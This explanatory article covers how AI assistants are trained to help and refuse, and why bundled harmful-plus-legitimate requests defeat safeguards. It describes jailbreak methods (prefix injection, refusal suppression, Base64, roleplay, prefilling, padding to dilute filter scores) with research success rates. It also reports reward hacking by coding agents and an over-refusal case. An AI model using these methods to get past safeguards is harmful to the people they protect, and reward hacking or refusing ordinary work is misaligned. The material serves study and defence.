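# Bundling harmful requests with legitimate tasks

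## How assistants are trained to help and to refuse

ChatGPT, Claude and similar AI assistants are large language models, which are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them to carry out users' requests, but to refuse requests that would cause harm. Most requests are clearly one kind or the other, but a composite request combines at least one harmful component with at least one legitimate one. A model that refuses a harmful request on its own may fulfil the same request when it is part of a larger task, and much of the reason is how developers train these models.

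Suppose someone uploads a list of a shop's customers and asks an assistant to sort it by town and to write an email to everyone on it that pretends to come from their bank and asks for their passwords. Sorting the list is ordinary office work, but the email is phishing, a fraud that tricks people into handing over their login details. The assistant can do both tasks and help with the fraud, refuse both and leave the list unsorted, or sort the list and decline to write the email.

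When a request bundles harmful and legitimate tasks, the right response seems to be to help with only the safe part, and an operator can instruct the model to do so. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes several system prompts for this purpose. The vaguest amounts to "Help as much as you safely can." More explicit versions tell the model to answer the benign part, leave out harmful operational detail and, if no safe version exists, refuse briefly.

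That fallback is necessary because some composite requests, unlike the separable one about the customer list, are inseparable: the assistant can't complete the legitimate part without the harmful part. For example, a user might ask for a French translation of a blackmail letter that he means to send to a man in Lyon. Translation is a legitimate task, but any faithful translation of this letter is itself a blackmail letter. The assistant can only do all of what he asks or none of it, though it might offer some other kind of help.

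Doing only the legitimate part of a request is different from being evasive. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), which compares ways of responding to requests a model might refuse, uses the term "partial compliance" for answers that look cooperative but are deliberately vague, with no indication that anything was held back. An assistant that sorts the list and openly declines the email does not belong in that category, because its user gets one component in full and knows that the other is missing.

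### The stages of training

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, through the network. They adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model writes fluently but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A pretrained model might continue with the same question about Germany, and then Italy, because it is extending a pattern.

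Supervised fine-tuning teaches this text-predicting model to respond to prompts. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The training task is still next-token prediction, but only the answer's tokens are scored. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, was trained on about a million, most of them machine-written.

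Imitation gives the model an answer to copy but doesn't show it which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers use those choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The usual method assumes that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

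Developers don't need a reward model for some kinds of work, because a program can check the answer. In mathematics, the program compares the final number with the known solution. In programming, it runs unit tests, which execute the model's code on known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A common rule, as Lambert describes it, gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for this approach. Because every training prompt had an unambiguous check, the developers of Mellum 2 never had to train a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the learning signal.

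Automatic checking made it possible to train models on much longer tasks. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical answer in early RLHF at around 500 tokens. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before answering, can produce more than 30,000 tokens on hard mathematics. Developers now apply the same kind of training to agents. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes a coding agent as a language model plus a harness, the software around it. The harness runs the tools the model calls (to open a file or execute a command, for example), adds the results to the model's input and repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. Zhang estimates that a single task can take an agent from ten to more than a hundred such turns. The reward still usually depends only on whether the task succeeded at the end. A test suite can establish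 that a program works, but it doesn't check whether the program is harmful unless someone adds a test for that.

### One number for a whole answer

The standard objective for reinforcement learning on a language model has two terms, a reward and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training looks for the π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

The symbols have the following meanings:

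- x is a prompt and y is a complete answer to it.
- π is the model in training, and π(·|x) is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers to x.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that answer, from a reward model or an automatic check.
- E is the average over the training prompts and over the answers that π itself writes.
- π_ref is the starting model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning, which stays fixed.
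- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities under π have moved from those under π_ref. It is zero when the two match.
- β sets the strength of the penalty. A large β holds the model close to where it started, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

In practice, developers estimate the penalty from the answers the model writes. If π has become eight times as likely as π_ref to write a certain answer, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1, and with β at 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's reward by about 0.21. The penalty exists because a reward model only approximates what people want, and under hard enough optimisation its scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because automatically checked rewards seemed less prone to this problem.

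With or without the penalty, r(x, y) is one number for the whole of y. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update rule in its simplest form:

( R(x, y) − b(x) ) · ∇ log π(y|x)

R is the reward, and b(x) is a baseline for the prompt, such as the average reward of the model's answers to it. The symbol ∇ marks the direction to change the weights to make y more likely. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per token, and the bracket multiplies every term by the same amount.

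In the phishing example, suppose the model sorts the list and writes the fraudulent email, and the answer earns an above-average reward. The update makes the tokens of both components more likely, and the reward weights them equally. If the answer earns a poor reward, the update makes both less likely. The reward doesn't indicate which component earned it. Working that out is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as answers get longer. In Zhang's example, a single wrong tool call at an agent's third turn receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Computing r from a safety score and a helpfulness score changes what earns the reward, but the problem remains if the two scores are combined into one number.

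A model can still learn to separate the two. Across many samples, some answers will contain the email and some will not. If those without it score higher, training will gradually remove the email and keep the sorting. This requires variation between the answers and a scorer that detects the difference. If a harmful component and a legitimate one always appear together, the reward provides no information for distinguishing them.

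A related failure can occur without an attacker. Reward hacking, in Gui's definition, happens when a model earns high reward without completing the intended task. The reward only partly captures what the developer wanted, and training strengthens any behaviour that earns it, including deleting the tests or writing code that recognises the test inputs. Gui gave coding models hard problems in an environment from which he had removed the answers, and nearly every model looked for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. He attributes this to a shortcut learned in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but the experiment observed finished models, not their training. It does show that a tendency to get the task done can extend to searching for the answers. Optimization pressure is a convenient name for both the push of training towards whatever earns reward and the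 resulting tendency to complete tasks.

### Refusals, filters and attacks

Developers train models to refuse with the same methods they use to train them to help. They add harmful prompts paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data, or reward refusals of such prompts during reinforcement learning. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, point out that the resulting model has been trained for language modelling, instruction following and safety, and that these objectives can conflict.

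Refusal training can also go too far, leaving users without help on legitimate tasks. Lambert describes an early chat model that was asked how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) and refused on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. He attributes such refusals to developers' choices of data and the instructions supplied at deployment, not to RLHF as a method.

Many companies add safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts before they reach the assistant or answers before they reach the user. Some also screen the assistant's written reasoning or its internal activity. A classifier can block a request that the assistant would have fulfilled, so an attacker may have to get past both the classifier and the assistant.

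A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a prompt the model would refuse and submits a modified version, hoping for an on-topic answer. How hard this is depends heavily on the developer. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four companies' leading models in July 2026 with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even after adding 500 combinations that experts put together.

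In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and a third party places instructions in material the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a document. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, trace agents' vulnerability to these attacks to the fact that the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a retrieved email all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, with only special markers to show where each begins. Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker inserts examples or feedback to teach the model behaviour the attacker chose.

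### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually summarise an attack by its attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge decides the model carried out within a stated number of attempts. The judge may be a person, another language model or a keyword search. The rate is useful within a single experiment, but comparing rates across papers is risky. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

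The number of attempts has the most obvious effect on an attack's success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on 1% of attempts succeeds at least once about 60% of the time over 90 attempts, and 98% of the time over 392. Huang and colleagues picked the best of 392 answers for their own method but took a single answer for a rival called GCG, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 undisguised, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best elaborate jailbreak in the study that supplied the prompts had scored 88%, under a somewhat different judge.

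Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack's score can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. They tested three small open models with an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases, and counted an answer as a success if it found none, scored the attack at 96.0%. A language model that assessed whether the answers were specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 answers selected from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

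A judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can still make a comparison between them misleading if it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

The choice of prompts can also distort the figure, because a model that answers an acceptable question has not failed. Those 160 prompts were meant to violate the usage policies of the large AI companies, but one was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which is not forbidden. Of the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

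Composite requests are even harder to judge. If a model sorts the customer list without writing or mentioning the fraudulent email, a keyword judge would record a successful attack because the response contains no refusal phrase. The same judge could record a refusal if the model writes the email and apologizes for doing so.

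## Jailbreaks that set helpfulness against safety

In some of the simplest jailbreaks, the legitimate part of the request is just an instruction about how to write the answer. The user asks for something harmful and adds that the reply must begin with a certain phrase or must not contain an apology. People routinely give assistants formatting instructions for ordinary reasons, and a model that ignored them would be annoying to use. In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed an explanation of how such instructions can override a refusal and tested it on the leading models of the time.

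### Two weaknesses in safety training

Wei and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to two weaknesses, one of which is competing objectives. A model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and on most prompts a single answer satisfies all three objectives. An attacker can write a prompt for which no such answer exists, because refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or writing text that pretraining made very unlikely.

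The other is mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of ordinary characters, from examples on the web without being trained to refuse harmful requests written that way. It can then read and answer such a request, but its refusal training doesn't carry over. Wei and colleagues give other examples, including ciphers, unusual output formats and long runs of unrelated requests.

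When objectives compete, the model's refusal training applies to the request, but other training outweighs it. In the Base64 case, the refusal training does not apply. Developers can narrow that gap in the training by collecting refusals for more kinds of prompt. When objectives compete, extra refusals only shift the balance between them, and the conflict remains.

### How the opening of an answer constrains the rest

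In an attack called prefix injection, the prompt combines a harmful request with an instruction to begin the answer with a phrase that implies the assistant has already agreed to help. The phrase itself is harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so instruction-following training favours writing it. The model then has to continue a text that includes its own agreement. In pretraining text, a refusal rarely comes immediately after an enthusiastic agreement, so the model is now unlikely to refuse and goes on to answer the harmful request.

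The probability of a whole answer shows why the order matters. For an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, it is a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each factor depends on the prompt x and on every token already written. If 99 out of 100 answers to a certain harmful request would normally open with a refusal, that figure describes only the first few factors. Once the agreeing phrase is in place, the outcome depends on how likely the model is to refuse after agreeing, and how often it normally refuses at the start is a poor guide to that.

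In a refusal suppression attack, the prompt forbids apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, it becomes less likely to begin with a typical refusal and more likely to begin answering. The attack then works like prefix injection, since pretraining favours finishing an answer over abruptly reversing it.

Both attacks work because training makes a harmful answer improbable without removing the model's ability to write one. Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a simpler procedure. They sampled repeatedly from models that had refused at first and sometimes got an unsafe answer.

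### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested 30 prompting methods, including controls, on GPT-4, its smaller predecessor GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They started with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which the companies had used to guide safety training. They then ran the three best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude with 317 more requests, which GPT-4 had generated and which both models refused when asked directly. The researchers did not look at this larger set until they had collected the data.

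They labelled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic response. They did not check whether the information was accurate. The table gives the success rates on the 32 requests.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% |
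| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 combined | 56% | 66% |
| The same three with added rules on style, format and type of text | 94% | 81% |

The versions with "Hello!" and with reversed rules are controls that keep the length and structure of the attack but remove the part that is supposed to cause the conflict. Both did worse on GPT-4, as the explanation predicts. The evidence is firmer for refusal suppression, which succeeded eight times while its control never did. Prefix injection succeeded seven times and its control twice, which is a small difference to draw conclusions from, and prefix injection never worked on Claude.

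On Claude, the separate success rates of prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 add up to 54%. Combined, the three attacks succeeded on 66% of requests, so the combination must have worked on some requests where each attack failed on its own. On GPT-4, the combination succeeded on 56% of requests, which is more than any single attack but less than the 81% that the separate rates add up to. The combinations also exploit both weaknesses, so we can't tell from their high success rates how much of the effect comes from competing objectives.

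The strongest combination did about as well on the 317 new requests, with success rates of 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude. An attacker who tried 28 of the methods on each of the original 32 requests would have succeeded on every request with either model. But Claude resisted all the roleplay attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them. It even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. That training gave no protection against the other methods.

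### The argument about scale

Wei and colleagues argue that more data and larger networks alone will not remove either weakness. They trace competing objectives to what training rewards, citing InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning objective included a penalty for drifting from an earlier model and a term for predicting pretraining text. In their view, even safety training therefore involved a trade-off between safety and behavior learned in pretraining.

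The part of the argument about the penalty is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, and if supervised fine-tuning has already taught the earlier model to refuse, the penalty protects refusals as well. But the general argument still holds, because assistants still learn to continue text before they learn to refuse, and developers still reward them for following instructions.

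With mismatched generalization, scale can make a model more vulnerable. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode Base64 reliably, and it gave unclear answers to 91% of the encoded requests and harmful answers to only 3%. GPT-4 could decode Base64 and gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 will not detect a harmful request written in it.

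### Conflict inside reward models

Wei and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' weights, so they could only infer the conflict from outputs. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for it in reward models, which supply the training signal. They used a public dataset of human comparisons with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 reward models from six small pretrained networks, some on the helpfulness part, some on the harmlessness part, and some on both.

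The clearest results come from a test that mixes dangerous requests with innocent ones that sound dangerous. A good reward model should prefer a refusal for the dangerous requests and an answer for the innocent ones. Models trained only for harmlessness were right on 98.7% of the dangerous requests but only 5.8% of the innocent ones. Those trained only for helpfulness were right on 11.5% of the dangerous requests and 91.4% of the innocent ones. Training for both gave 86.1% and 63.9%, which is much better balanced but below the best single-goal score for each type of request.

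Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the neurons (the network's individual computing units) most active on each kind of data. About half were the same for both goals, compared with 30% expected by chance. In the models trained on both goals, switching off these shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

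In a further experiment, they copied the shared neurons' activity from each kind of specialist into the mixed models. On harmlessness tasks, the two sources tended to push accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that the goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the effect was close to zero. These networks are tiny by current standards, and a larger one might keep the goals more separate. Still, the study establishes that the conflict can arise in the scores an assistant will learn to maximise, before anyone trains the assistant.

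### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might comply with a jailbreak because the prompt disguised the harm, or it might detect the harm and comply anyway. Researchers can tell which happened in an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, by examining its internal activity while it processes the prompt.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied prefilling, which is closely related to prefix injection. Some software lets users write the first words of the assistant's answer themselves, so they don't have to prompt the model to produce them. Prefilling therefore isolates the second half of Wei and colleagues' explanation, that an agreeable opening makes the model more likely to comply in the rest of its answer. On a small Qwen model, a short affirmative prefill cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

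Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to estimate how strongly that state represented a request as harmful. The average score was 0.98 for the harmful requests that the model went on to fulfil and 0.06 for harmless ones. The prefill could not have changed these scores, because the probe reads the state at the end of the user's prompt, before the answer begins. The model therefore answered these requests despite strongly representing them as harmful. With a weaker prefill, which led to 41 refusals and 29 harmful answers, higher harm scores were associated with refusal, though only moderately. So the internal representation of harm still has some influence on refusal, but a strong enough prefill overrides it.

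The first half of the answer mattered most. When Kwon artificially strengthened the harm signal during that half, the model refused 42% of the time, about the same as when he strengthened it throughout. When he strengthened it only in the second half, the model refused 6% of the time. He also tested a model with no safety training and found that it relied on the prefilled words in much the same way. When he stopped the early part of its answer from drawing on them, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while an equivalent disruption elsewhere had no effect. Most of the prefill's effect therefore seems to come from ordinary text continuation. This supports what Wei and colleagues say about pretraining, although the word "competition" may suggest more conflict than there is.

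In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) placed harmful requests inside four fictional or professional scenarios and gave them to four open-weight models. Average refusal rates fell from 41–99% to 0–10%. For three of the models, the researchers also removed a standard system message from the roleplay prompts, which may explain part of the drop.

They wrote a harmless counterpart to each request and measured how differently the model represented the two, as a fraction of the difference without roleplay. In three of the models, when roleplay overturned a refusal, the fraction was 0.75 to 0.80 where the model read the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before its answer began. When the model refused despite the roleplay, the fraction just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. The model still represented the distinction between harmful and harmless requests,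 but the distinction had much less influence on how the answer started.

Restoring the lost difference at that point brought refusals back, in some settings for every request. This is not a ready-made defence, though. A related adjustment, which reversed the effect of the fictional scenario, raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The researchers also tested the parts of the roleplay by adding them one at a time. Adding instructions about the task and the form of the answer to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 54 points, and then adding a persona raised it by only 12 more. The larger effect of the instructions fits the account of refusal suppression.

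The gap between recognition and refusal may arise because models learn the two at different stages. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training. The model learned to represent moral distinctions during pretraining, but the internal signal that triggers refusal came largely from later training. That signal responded to a narrow cue for harm and made little use of the model's broader moral knowledge. Wei and colleagues had suggested that removing the conflict might require building in human values from pretraining onwards, but OLMo-3 already had moral knowledge from pretraining and its refusals mostly bypassed it. The causal test covered only 42 pairs of requests on one model, and Llama's refusals appeared to draw on a wider range of moral content.

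Commercial systems show signs of the same gap. When asked, every model on Timm and colleagues' leaderboard classified nearly all of the chemical and explosives requests as harmful. The models included Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on which hundreds of the researchers' jailbreaks worked reliably.

### How these attacks fare on current models

Fixed templates of the kind that worked in 2023 now almost always fail against the best-defended systems. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Base64, ciphers, roleplay, encyclopedia-style framing and similar disguises on two Anthropic models, with about 47,000 attempts on each. The attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, where success meant that at least four of five AI judges agreed the attempt had worked.

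Attacks that adapt to the model succeed more often. When another model rewrote the prompts in response to the target's answers, the success rate was 8.5% on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on the newer Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording, with no feedback from the target, succeeded on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 but 7.6% of those to Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of that increase. Even so, the results don't support the idea that each new version will be safer than the last.

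The best defences seem to come from work aimed specifically at jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his team had broken every frontier model it tested, but that dedicated engineering had made this much harder. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI credits the strongest results on its leaderboard to more than a year of investment in layered defences. It estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with its tools would cost over $14,000, if one exists. Its tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers. They also came after Anthropic had fixed a cybersecurity jailbreak that had led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

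Where outside defences are missing or ineffective, the opening of the answer is still a serious weak point. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested a recent model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they started its answer with the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4%. As Wei and colleagues predicted, a model can evidently be far more capable than GPT-4 and still be vulnerable to a version of this attack.

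A company that runs its own model can stop accepting prefilled answers, as Anthropic did with Claude 4.6, according to Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this once people have downloaded it. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that these models have to depend mainly on safeguards inside the model.

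This makes it harder to judge the stronger claim by Wei and colleagues that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training. The low jailbreak success rates on Claude were measured on a whole system, which may include filters, so they do not show that training has resolved the conflict between helpfulness and safety. The Kimi results are closer to a test of the model's own refusals, which failed.

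Safety-capability parity may be easier to approach than it sounds, because a detector can use the model's own understanding. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), prefix injection succeeded 98.2% of the time on an undefended open model. Adding a detector that reads the model's internal state and triggers a refusal if it finds harm reduced the success rate to 3.3%.

However, such a detector's usefulness depends on how accurately it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Kwon's probe gave harmful requests an average score of 0.97 when they resembled its training examples but 0.49 when they used different wording. Training it on more varied requests made it more sensitive, but also increased the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts it flagged from 12% to 64%.

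## Harmless tasks added around a harmful request

The legitimate part of a composite request can also be a whole task, such as writing a chapter of a novel. *Prompt Packer* (Jiang, Chen and Tang, 2023) describes an early attack of this kind, based on the idea that developers mostly teach refusal with single-purpose prompts. A model given a prompt with two purposes may therefore respond to the harmless one on the surface and miss the harmful one underneath.

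Jiang and colleagues automated two disguises. In the talking disguise, a model reads the harmful request and describes an unpleasant person who might have sent it. The target model then has to answer the request in that person's character. They based this on the psychological principle that people prefer to deal with others who resemble them. In the writing disguise, a model rewrites the request as an outline for a novel, and the target model has to continue the story, emphasizing technical detail.

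Both disguises worked very well on 2023 models. On 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, the writing disguise succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4, 96% on ChatGPT and 91% on ChatGLM2-6B, a small open Chinese model. The same requests succeeded 6% or 7% of the time without the disguise. The talking disguise's lowest success rate was 83.5%, on GPT-4 with AdvBench requests.

These figures include retries. If ChatGPT rated an answer harmless, the attack ran again, up to five times for the writing disguise and ten for the talking disguise. ChatGPT also produced the final scores. Its ratings for the writing disguise matched human ratings 82% of the time, so some of the recorded successes are probably mistakes. But retries can't explain the whole effect. If undisguised requests succeed 7% of the time, five independent attempts at each would succeed on at most about 30% of them.

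A harmful request disguised as a writing task barely contains two separate tasks, because the chapter the user asks for consists largely of the harmful instructions. Among later attacks, ReNeLLM rewrites a harmful request and nests it inside a scenario, while SequentialBreak puts it in a series of otherwise harmless prompts. A model could answer the harmless prompts in such a series and skip the harmful one.

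### Diluting a harmful request

In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) turn the packing idea into a mathematical problem of finding which harmless tasks, and how many, would make a harmful request look ordinary. They call the harmful component the target task, the harmless components auxiliary tasks, and the whole set a bundle.

Their theory starts with a collection of n tasks. Each task i has a score εᵢ, the probability that some judge, such as a person or a safety classifier, would label it harmful. Imagine an observer who knows only that the user wants one of these tasks and considers them all equally likely. That observer would put the probability of a harmful aim at the average score, which Tian and Tandon call the prior:

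ρ = (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ) / n

The observer then sees a bundle x of k tasks. The user's real aim must be one of those k, but the observer can't tell which, so the estimate becomes the average over the bundle:

r(x) = (sum of the scores of the tasks in x) / k

Treating the k tasks as equally likely is correct if the user picked the auxiliary tasks at random. A real attacker would pick the most innocent-looking ones, so r(x) describes an observer who ignores the attacker's strategy.

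In this theory, the harmful aim is perfectly hidden when r(x) = ρ, because seeing the bundle leaves the observer's estimate unchanged. An attacker could always achieve this by including every task in the collection, but then the target would be one item in a very long list. The useful problem is to find a small bundle that does the same. Rearranging r(x) = ρ gives a condition on the auxiliaries:

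sum of (ρ − εᵢ) over the auxiliary tasks = ε_b − ρ

Here ε_b is the target's score, so the right-hand side is how far that score exceeds the prior. Each auxiliary that scores below the prior offsets part of the excess, and for an exact match the offsets must add up to exactly that excess. This resembles the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given figure. Tian and Tandon show how to turn any subset sum problem into a question about bundles, so deciding whether an exact match exists within a size limit is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

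This result offers little protection, because an attacker doesn't need an exact match. Tian and Tandon also solve two easier versions of the problem.

If the attacker could include a fraction of a task, the best strategy would be to add auxiliaries in full, starting with the lowest score, and then only as much of the last one as it takes to reach the prior. Tian and Tandon call this a water-filling solution. In practice, the attacker can only include whole tasks, but the fractional total gives a lower limit on the number of auxiliaries that an exact match requires.

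In the other version, a filter accepts any bundle whose average score is at or below a threshold τ. The attacker again adds auxiliaries from the lowest score upwards and stops as soon as the bundle passes. If any bundle can pass, this greedy rule finds the smallest one. The lowest-scoring auxiliaries give the lowest possible average for a given size, so if the greedy bundle fails, every other bundle of that size does too.

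One of Tian and Tandon's targets is a request for ways to get around plagiarism-detection software. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored it 0.9975. Adding a grammar exercise that scored 0.00014 lowers the average to about 0.50, and a bundle of four tasks, three of them similarly harmless, averages 0.25. The harmless tasks add almost nothing to the sum, so the average for k tasks is roughly 0.9975/k. The average is 0.111 for nine tasks and 0.100 for ten, so the attacker needs ten to get below 0.103, the prior Tian and Tandon use in their calculations.

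The prior of 0.103 assumes a population in which 10% of tasks are harmful. The researchers made this assumption because two-thirds of the tasks in their collection were harmful, which would have made the prior 0.65. With a prior of 0.103, the water-filling solution needed a median of 9.7 tasks, including the target. If only 1% of tasks were harmful, the prior would be about 0.016. Even 50 auxiliary tasks with scores of zero would then leave the plagiarism bundle at 0.0196, which is still above the prior.

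### Average scores and highest scores

An average is an odd thing for a safety filter to use. It gives the probability that a task picked at random from the bundle is harmful, whereas the purpose of a filter is to detect whether anything in the bundle is harmful. If the labels are independent, the probability that at least one task is harmful is

1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₖ)

Adding a task can never lower this number. A simpler filter, which uses the highest score of any component, has the same advantage. For the plagiarism request, the highest score is 0.9975 whether the bundle has one task, four or ten. Similarly, sorting the customer list does not make the phishing email less fraudulent.

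Even so, a standard type of probe scores every token in a prompt and averages the scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts that combined such a request with whole repositories of ordinary code. The table compares three of the probes with a language model given the same prompts.

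| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe using the average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Probe using the highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Probe using the highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe missed only 14% of attacks in short prompts, so the padding accounts for most of its failures. Taking the highest running average fixed that but raised many more false alarms, because a long prompt has more harmless passages that could score highly by chance. A filter that scores tasks one by one would have the same problem. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tasks, and its errors were independent, it would flag 18% of harmless prompts with 20 tasks. The probe with ten-token windows, which also learns how much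 weight to give each token, did well on both missed attacks and false alarms.

Lowering the threshold can also help. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports a test in which adding harmless sentences to a harmful prompt lowered its average score from 7.86 to −3.8, below the detector's threshold. But entirely harmless prompts scored about −24. With the threshold reset to about −18, where it would flag 1% of harmless prompts, the detector caught every harmful prompt tested, with up to 256 added sentences. Padding can't pull a prompt's average below the padding's own average, which in this test was well above the new threshold. An attacker might still find padding with a much lower score.

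Dilution also affects separate safety classifiers. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines requests for ordinary tasks, such as translation or summary, on harmful text that the user supplies. Surrounding the harmful text with a longer harmless one lowered the detection rates of four safeguards by at least 25 percentage points.

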